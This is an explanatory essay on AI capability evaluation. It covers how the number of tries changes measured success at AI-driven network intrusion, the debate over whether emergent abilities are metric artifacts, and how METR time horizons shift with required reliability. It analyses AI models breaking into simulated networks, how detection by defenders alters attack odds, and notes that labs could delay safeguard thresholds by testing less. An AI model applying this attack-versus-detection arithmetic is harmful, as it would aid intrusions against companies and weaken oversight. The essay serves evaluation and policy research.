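| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
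| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The two rules show progress at different times. As success on a single try rises from 2% to 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten climbs almost to its maximum, while the chance of ten in ten stays near zero. As single-try success improves further, the first chance can hardly rise and the second rises sharply. At that stage, an analyst using the first rule would report that progress had stalled, and one using the second would report a breakthrough, as with the easy and hard tasks earlier.

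The chance of at least one success in ten tries reaches 50% when a single try succeeds 6.7% of the time, and the chance of ten successes in ten reaches 50% when a single try succeeds 93.3% of the time. If the log-odds of success on a single try rise by two a year, as in the earlier invented example, the first happens about 16 months before the single-try success rate reaches 50%, and the second about 16 months after. The two rules therefore give dates about 32 months apart for the same models.

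This also means that a 50% time horizon with ten tries per task is the same as a 6.7% time horizon with one try. Allowing ten tries makes the horizon longer but, like any change of reliability level, affects its doubling time only if the models' success curves differ in slope.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is a risky assumption across a whole task suite. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 30% because it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. Ten tries per task would still leave it at 30%, when the formula predicts 97%. METR's data tend toward this pattern, since in most sets of repeated runs on one task, the runs either all succeed or all fail. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately. Similarly, a model with a 30% success rate on The Last Ones wouldn't necessarily break into 97% of similar networks if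 it had ten tries at each, because every try might fail on some of them.

The right rule depends on the attacker. Someone who can try again with little effort or risk, and who can tell when a try has worked, needs only one success. A criminal attacking a company that doesn't monitor its network is in this position, so a model with a 10% success rate is already a serious problem for that company. AISI's early ranges resemble this case, because they had no active defenders and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms.

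The success rate on a single try is the right measure for an attacker who expects to be caught after one failure. Many attackers fall between that case and having unlimited tries. Suppose that defenders notice each failed try half the time and shut the attacker out when they do. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries then has an 18% chance of getting in within ten tries, compared with 65% if failures go unnoticed. For a model that succeeds on 30% of tries, the chance is 46% instead of 97%. The better model's relative advantage is larger when defenders are watching, because it needs fewer tries and so is less likely to be detected before it succeeds.

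For criminals who attack many separate victims, the suitable measure is the expected number of successes, as in the earlier example of 1,000 attacks a year, rather than the chance that at least one attack succeeds or that all do. Against ten companies, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 90% increases the expected number of victims from three to nine, but the chance of at least one victim rises only from 97% to almost 100%.

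Requiring ten successes in ten attempts makes sense for someone who needs the model to succeed every time, such as a defender using it to secure ten machines when one weak machine would let an intruder in. It is a poor test of danger, because Mythos Preview, with a 30% success rate per run, would almost never pass it but could still take over a simulated company network.

Evaluators who want to rule out an ability face the opposite difficulty, since the date of a first completion depends partly on how many runs they do. A model with a 7% chance of finishing a range will finish at least once in ten runs about half the time, and in fifty runs about 97% of the time. A regulator that required safeguards after a first completion would also have to set the number of runs, because a laboratory could otherwise delay the requirement by testing less. Fifty runs need not be expensive, since at the median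 cost per run, fifty runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $8,400.

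## Whether sudden jumps in ability come from the metric

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether jumps like this reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or only the way those abilities are scored. Abilities that seem to appear this way are called emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined them as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a chart of test scores against model size, the scores stay close to the level of random guessing up to some size and then rise well above that level. Size here means either the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or the amount of computing used in training, since the two usually grow together.

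Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of sudden jumps in ability. GPT-3, OpenAI's model family from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did the same until 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

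In each case, extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail. If dangerous abilities also emerge this way, we can't foresee an unsafe model by extending the trend from current safe ones. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility, and listed deception and writing harmful content among the risks that might emerge.

### The argument that the metric makes the jump

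*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score models' answers.

Their first premise is that models improve smoothly at the level of single tokens. A model's loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of their size. The second premise is that many tests turn this smooth quantity into a score in a way that bends or breaks it. A test with five-digit answers usually gives credit only if every digit is right, so by the product rule the score is p to the fifth power. (This assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they aren't, but find the approximation close enough.)

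Suppose that the loss starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters:

| Parameters | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

An evaluator who plots the chance of getting all five tokens right sees almost no success in the two smallest models and then what looks like a new ability in larger ones, even though the number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls steadily as models grow.

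Small test sets make the jump look more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the billion-parameter model would score zero about 16% of the time. On 10,000 questions, even the smallest model would get about three right.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a cut-off too. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 48% to 52%, its answer changes from wrong to right, but its Brier score (here, the squared difference between that probability and 1) falls only from 0.27 to 0.23.

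Alpay and Alakkad have since proved more generally that, whatever the cut-off, a thresholded score can flip from 0 to 1 while the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. In their example, a model's confidence at scale λ is 1 − 1/λ and the cut-off is 0.9. The score flips at λ = 10, although confidence is only 0.011 higher than at λ = 9.

So a jump in a thresholded score doesn't establish a jump in the underlying ability. But the theorem can't show that any particular jump was an artifact. It also concerns only a single cut-off. The score on a whole multiple-choice test jumps only if many of its questions cross the cut-off at about the same model size. If they cross at widely different sizes, the average score rises gradually even though every question is marked right or wrong.

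### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked only exact answers as correct, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. The jump disappeared, and the models improved gradually with size.

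They also generated more questions and found that every model beat chance even when only exact answers counted. Accuracy fell with answer length at about the rate the product rule predicts. This is strong evidence because only the scoring changed between the two charts. But the experiment covers only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so it can't show how smoothly performance changes between those two sizes.

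The next test used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. If emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. An automatic measure flagged possible emergence under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases used either exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that counts only the model's top option. Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

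The 92% figure means less if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, because most findings of any kind would then appear under them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also questions the automatic measure, which compares the full range of a model family's scores with the typical change in score from one model size to the next. The survey finds that jumps remain under a different metric on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

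Schaeffer and colleagues argue more convincingly that a few jumps will appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations in which to look for one.

The last test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was an attempt to create emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by the share of photographs whose error fell below a cut-off they chose, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar jump in handwritten character recognition by requiring a model to classify several characters in a row correctly.

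This shows that a researcher can create the appearance of emergence, but not that anyone had done so in the language results. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may have real emergent abilities, and that they couldn't test several of the models in question because these were private.

### Jumps that survive a graded score

If the metric causes the jump, the jump should disappear under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this by training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They saved copies of each model throughout training and ran them on 12 English and Chinese test sets. They then plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

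On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, the turning point stayed at the same loss.

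Du and colleagues explain that the Brier score can fall without a model getting any better at answering the questions, so its fall before the turning point doesn't support Schaeffer and colleagues. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (in the version that adds up the squared errors for all the options). A model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being overconfident. Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in the LaMDA results. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model had a better Brier score than random guessing, although this depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the score.

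In Du and colleagues' results, scores climb gradually rather than jump once the loss falls below 2.2. Models may also have been improving during the flat stretch before that. A smooth S-shaped curve looks flat far below its midpoint, and even with the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the English exam set, a gain in accuracy of less than about 0.7 percentage points would be hard to tell from noise. The result still counts against the view that a continuous metric always reveals steady progress. The 2.2 figure has little use outside this study, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

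Most charts of emergence plot one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. These small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

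The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, a model's loss on the worst token in each answer. Because the worst token decides the score, this measure is still partly all-or-nothing, like exact marking. Their experiment on MMLU avoids that problem. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions again split into two groups, even when measured by ordinary loss on the answers. Much of that split came from whether a version had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a less interesting ability than knowing the answers.

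On this account both sides are partly right. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, so the jump is real, but the chance that a training run produces the ability changes smoothly with model size. If the chance is 20% at one size and 40% at the next, a developer who trains one model at each size has a 32% chance of seeing only the larger model succeed, and would naturally attribute the success to its size. The developer also has a 12% chance of seeing only the smaller model succeed.

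Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden jumps inside public models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. No scoring rule can explain that rise, because the argument that jumps are artifacts of the metric assumes that this probability changes smoothly.

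The rise coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens affect the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, that earlier version gained most of the ability. More of the larger models made the jump, and they made it sooner on average. But these jumps occurred on single prompts during training. A test that averages over many prompts, each learned at a different time, could still show a smooth rise.

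*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and that researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

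Evidence that researchers offer for the artifact view can be ambiguous. In the panel of real models that Alpay and Alakkad tested, the graded score was less smooth than they described. On the six questions where the exact score jumped, none of the eight weaker models earned more than one graded point out of six, and the ninth earned all six, so the graded score jumped too.

### Artifact, predictable, unimportant

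The artifact argument does not show that the jump was predictable or that it is nothing to worry about, though people often take it to show both. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer as suggesting that the work could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable abilities.

A jump can be an artifact and still take everyone by surprise. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives a formula for when a smooth curve crosses a line. If the loss at scale x is F + Cx^(−α), where F is a floor that it never goes below, then it reaches a target ε at

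x = (C / (ε − F))^(1/α)

If C = 1, α = 0.5 and the target loss is 0.1, a curve with a floor of zero reaches the target at a scale of 100, and a curve with a floor of 0.05 reaches it at 400. At a scale of 4, where a forecaster might have data, the two curves give losses of 0.50 and 0.55. An error of 0.05 in measuring the loss of small models can therefore cause a fourfold error in the predicted scale at which the ability appears.

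Forecasters face the same difficulty in practice. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving even in models that scored no better than guessing, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise sharply. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolating performance on particular tasks as still difficult, even with carefully built metrics.

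A jump can also be real and predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds. Each abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence at some point between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. An attention head that tracks the previous token always formed first, giving a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training run. Training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump was under way. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to 20 new runs in two new set-ups, and the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

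This worked because researchers already knew which component comes before the ability. But when Howe built a set-up in which the same head was useful for something else, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could never form. Combining the head with an early change in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

A jump that comes from the metric can still matter, because a smooth rise in the accuracy of each step can cause a sudden rise in completed attacks. Suppose that an attack has 50 independent steps, and that success on each step goes from 90% to 95%, 98% and 99% over four generations of models. Accuracy on each step rises smoothly, and by less each time. But if criminals make 200 attempts with each generation, they complete about 1, 15, 73 and 121 attacks. This jump is an artifact in the sense that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, but the additional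 attacks still harm people.

The continuous metric isn't always closer to the truth, either. If the right answer to a sum is 12,345, then 12,346 and 92,345 each have one wrong digit, so an edit distance that counts digits scores them equally, even though the first is off by 1 and the second by 80,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task, and not only on the mathematical form of the metric. For arithmetic, getting the whole answer right is a sensible definition of mastery. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people care about.

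Some real jumps in ability pose no danger. Howe and Baherwani et al. observed very small models abruptly learning to repeat a sequence, which is a harmless ability.

The jump on Zero Energy surprised AISI and prompted new official advice, but the published results can't show whether it was an artifact.

### From short answers to dangerous tasks

None of these experiments tested a dangerous ability. Howe's models had two layers, Baherwani and colleagues' models had at most 410 million parameters, and even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, dates from 2020. The tasks had short answers, and the researchers knew the correct tokens in advance.

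A hacking task has no such answer key. A model may take thousands of actions, and many different routes may lead to the same server, so evaluators can't simply replace the pass/fail score with an underlying smooth measure such as per-token error. If they count steps or milestones instead, they again have to decide how much weight to give each one.

The studies also plot ability against model size, training loss or training steps, while governments want to know when abilities will arrive. In the five-token table, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 2% to 37% as the model grows a hundredfold. If the largest models grew fourfold a year, that growth would take a little over three years, and the rise would seem gradual to anyone following the releases.

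Improvements other than model size can also make abilities appear sooner. Wei and colleagues recount that one method of teaching models to follow instructions first seemed to need 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and better training later let a model with 1.3 billion outperform much larger ones in human ratings. A new training method can therefore bring an ability to a model no larger than its predecessor, and a chart of ability against model size would not show when this will happen.

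Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model, so it's unknown whether frontier models also split into two groups. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the split was widest near the size at which an ability first became learnable, and the largest models mostly succeeded. If that holds for frontier models, chance matters most for the newest abilities, which are the ones evaluators are trying to detect. One model's failure on a test would then be weak evidence that a model of the same size from a different developer would also fail.

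The arithmetic of thresholds applies to models of any size and to any subject, so partial credit can still give early warning. A flat partial-credit score is less reassuring, because in the runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the correct token was still very small in the last saved copy of the model before the jump.

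## How required success rates change the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon also uses pass/fail marks, but it combines hundreds of them into a task length. The required success rate affects how fast that length grows only if the slope of the success curve differs between models. METR's formula and results can be used to check whether it does.

### From pass marks to a trend line

METR's first task suite, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), has 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person no more than 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, such as writing a program to convert data from one format to another, which takes 56 minutes. The last seven are research-engineering problems rated at eight hours each. The current, larger suite has about 80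 families of similar tasks.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Fithian notes that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

Some tasks give AI models' attempts a graded result, such as how fast a program runs. METR converts these results to a pass or a fail, using human performance as the threshold. On the hardest research tasks, most of the early models' partial progress therefore counted as zero.

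METR then fits a curve to each model's results separately:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the slope β and the 50% horizon h, which is the value of t at which p is one half. Doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success if β is 1, and cuts them by about a third if β is 0.6. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so 16 tasks from one family count only as much as four unrelated ones.

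To find the horizon at some other reliability level, rearrange the formula to give t:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. This is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

Finally, METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

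### When the reliability level changes the growth rate

Taking logarithms splits the horizon into two parts:

ln(horizon at p) = ln(h) + (1/β) × ln(1/p − 1)

As before, the second part drops out of the growth rate if it is constant. If β changes over time, the second part changes by a different amount at each reliability level, though at 50% it is always zero. So growth is the same at every reliability level if and only if β stays constant.

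Suppose that over 12 months the best models' 50% horizon rises from one hour to eight, while β rises from 0.6 to 0.8:

| Reliability level | Horizon at the start | Horizon after 12 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 hours | 45 hours | 5.5 months |
| 50% | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4.0 months |
| 80% | 6 minutes | 85 minutes | 3.1 months |
| 99% | 1.7 seconds | 92 seconds | 2.1 months |

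All four doubling times describe the same models. The curve got steeper, so the models improved more at tasks they could already do fairly reliably than at those they rarely completed. If β had instead fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 while the 50% horizon grew eightfold, the 80% horizon would have doubled only every 5.5 months.

The 80% horizon can't grow faster than the 50% horizon forever, because it can never exceed the 50% horizon. In the table it starts at a tenth of the 50% horizon, so it can double at most 3.3 more times than the 50% horizon does, however steep the curve becomes. If slopes kept falling, though, the 80% horizon could fall behind without limit.

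### The rates METR measured

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), and the 80% horizon every 213 days. (A revised version of the study gives the 207 and 204 days mentioned earlier.) Over six years, the difference between 212 and 213 days is about a twentieth of a doubling. But the horizons themselves were much shorter at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

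Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole trend line without making it steeper.

The agreement between 212 and 213 days is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 80% horizon isn't measured separately. One of the study's main authors explains in a METR note on the method's limitations that both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. A model that improves only on very long tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve. The author describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The agreement does show that the fitted slopes had no overall trend between 2019 and early 2025.

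Some later figures look different. When METR tested GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, an online post, set its results beside those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 added, the formula gives these slopes:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.0 |
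| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.6 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, the slope fell with each of these models, so the choice of reliability level affected the growth rate. From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.2 months and the 80% horizon every 5.1 months.

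Four models are too few to establish this, and the last one, Opus 4.6, matters most. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the suite, which left few hard enough to show where its success rate drops. METR also changed its suite between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, although when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, most results stayed within the old confidence intervals.

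A fitting mistake also affected the first three rows, but correcting it would make the fall in slope larger. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that discouraged steep curves. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, the penalty made every curve a little too shallow, lowered 80% horizons in general, and tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models while lengthening those of strong ones. The last effect made growth at 50% look slightly too fast. For recent models the correction was as much as 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with the roughly ten doublings between 2019 and early 2025, but it could noticeably change a rate estimated from a single year.

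### Other curves through the same results

METR's note also tests whether the logistic curve itself causes shallow slopes. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models sometimes do. If a model passes only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the best fit becomes much flatter to account for those failures.

In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. With no failures on short tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply, which brought the two horizons closer together.

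METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and some assumed no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of method, because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

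Those ranges are wide enough to reverse the comparison in the table of slopes. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.6 and the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed the same, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.8 months and the 80% horizon every 3.5 months. The 80% trend would then be the faster one, even though the attempts and the pass marks were the same.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models gave the best predictions. Fithian found the same with a larger set of measures. The falling slopes in the table are therefore a poor reason to think that 80% horizons are growing more slowly.

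But this doesn't prove that all models have the same slope. With so few tasks, the estimate of each model's own slope is noisy, so a shared slope could predict better even if the true slopes differed somewhat. Using a shared slope also forces the 50% and 80% doubling times to match, so if both come out at four months, that isn't evidence that the models have the same slope.

Errors in the human times flatten the curves too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks therefore look longer or shorter than they are, which makes success seem to depend less on length than it does. This tends to make 80% horizons too short, and it makes 50% horizons too long for the most capable models.

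METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from 70 to 76 minutes. With a shared slope, the corrected figures are 7 hours 51 minutes and 90 minutes. The two methods' results are much closer after the correction, which suggests that noisy task lengths cause much of the dispute over slopes. However, METR is very unsure of the correction and can't rule out that the 50% horizon should be reduced by anywhere from nothing to 60%.

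The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. On METR's private tasks alone, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this excludes a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate near the upper end of the suite's range.

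Changes in method affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in late November 2026, in which doubling times changed by less than 10%, also included a version that counted people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer than METR estimates. This raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. Even if the weakest models all got the smallest increase and the strongest all got the largest, the gap between them would grow by only a fifth of a doubling. Spread over ten doublings, that would change the growth rate by about 2%.

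The same arithmetic makes short trends fragile, since a fifth of a doubling is about 7% of the growth in a year with three doublings. METR's note on limitations mentions a related worry, that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times and rely on experts' estimates instead. If those estimates are too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months across METR's old and new suites. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of 212 days. Changing the reliability level moved the original estimate by one day, far less than changing the period did. In an exploratory analysis of 2024 models alone, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about three months.

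The new suite should also help measure the 50% horizons of the best models. The old one had no task much longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

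### A typical task or a random one

Even with perfect data, "succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks" could mean that the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it would complete 80% of one-hour tasks picked at random. Jonas Moss calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026).

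A model's 80% time horizon is shorter for tasks drawn at random than for typical tasks, because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy tasks raise it. In an invented example, a model has an 80% chance of passing a typical one-hour task, which is odds of four to one. A third of one-hour tasks are typical. Another third are easier, with odds 16 times better, and the model passes 98% of them. The last third are harder, with odds 16 times worse, and it passes 20%. Its chance of passing a random one-hour task is therefore 66%, so the tasks would have to be shorter for it to pass 80% of them.

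The effect disappears when the required success rate is 50%, at least if difficulties are spread evenly on both sides of the typical task. If the model has a 50% chance on a typical task, the same changes in odds give it a 94% chance on the easier tasks and a 6% chance on the harder ones. The average is still 50%, so the 50% horizon is the same under both definitions.

Moss fitted a statistical model to METR's results, with a separate difficulty estimate for each task. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a typical task but only 48 seconds for a randomly chosen one. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had overstated what models can do at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten, because its figure described typical tasks and practical users care about random ones.

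A tenfold or twentyfold change in the horizon moves forecasts less than one might expect. Moss estimated when models would reach an 80% horizon of one month of human work, under different assumptions about growth:

| Assumed growth | Typical task | Random task |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | April 2028 | June 2029 |

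The delay is between 11 and 20 months. With exponential growth, it is about 20 months, because going from 48 seconds to 21 minutes takes a little under five doublings, and Moss estimates 4.3 months for each. The choice between exponential and accelerating growth moves the random-task dates by a similar amount, and Moss found that METR's data fit all of these growth patterns about equally well.

People who work with METR accepted the distinction but disputed the conclusions Moss drew from it. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, easy or hard, so the curve already reflects the spread in difficulty. METR doesn't identify which tasks are of average difficulty for their length, so it can't calculate a typical horizon. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5,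 the researcher compared METR's figure of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one.

A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar model and agreed that the random-task definition is the right one. But the statistician's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent systems. The statistician suspected that Moss had mixed real variation in task difficulty with errors in the estimates of task length. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate of their length, and these can look surprisingly hard or easy because the estimate is wrong. Including them makes difficulty seem to vary more than it does, which would push the random-task horizon down.

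Moss conceded that calling METR's figure a typical horizon was wrong, but didn't accept that it was a random-task horizon either. METR's side has the better argument on the main point, since a curve fitted to all attempts averages over easy and hard tasks, even if a logistic curve can only do so roughly. The size of the 80% horizon is still unsettled. Two careful analyses using the same definition and much the same data produced one estimate above METR's and one below it.

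The exchange also changes what the slope β means. When β is fitted to all the tasks, it reflects both how quickly a model's success declines with task length and how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's newer tasks could therefore change β even if the models stayed the same. If long, open-ended tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, the best models' success curves will flatten, and their 80% horizons will seem to fall further behind their 50% horizons.

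Differences between kinds of work may be larger than any of these. In a critical commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal research work and 41 times Google's.

### Success rates of 98% or 99%

In its note on limitations, METR says that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure would be damaging or hard to spot. METR publishes no time horizons for success rates that high, but it expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar to each other.

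The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model, but the results aren't believable. It divides the 50% horizon by 99^(1/β), which makes the answer extremely sensitive to the slope. Using the figures in the earlier table, the 99% horizon would be about 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. It would have halved in a year when the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. With METR's shared-slope fit, the figure for Opus 4.6 would be about two minutes. The test results aren't precise enough to show which estimate is closer.

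The suite is too small to measure the 99% horizon directly. Its roughly 230 tasks span about 16 doublings of length, or about 14 tasks per doubling. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 14 tasks 87% of the time if the tasks were independent, but a model with a rate of 95% would still do so 49% of the time, so passing all 14 is poor evidence for the higher rate. Rerunning the same tasks adds little information because repeated runs on one task often end the same way.

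The note on limitations estimates that METR would need about 300 tasks for each range of lengths, and they would have to be highly varied because a narrow set could easily leave out the kind of task that a model fails in real use. The share of broken or wrongly marked tasks would have to be far below 1%. If one task in 50 were impossible because of an error in its instructions, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

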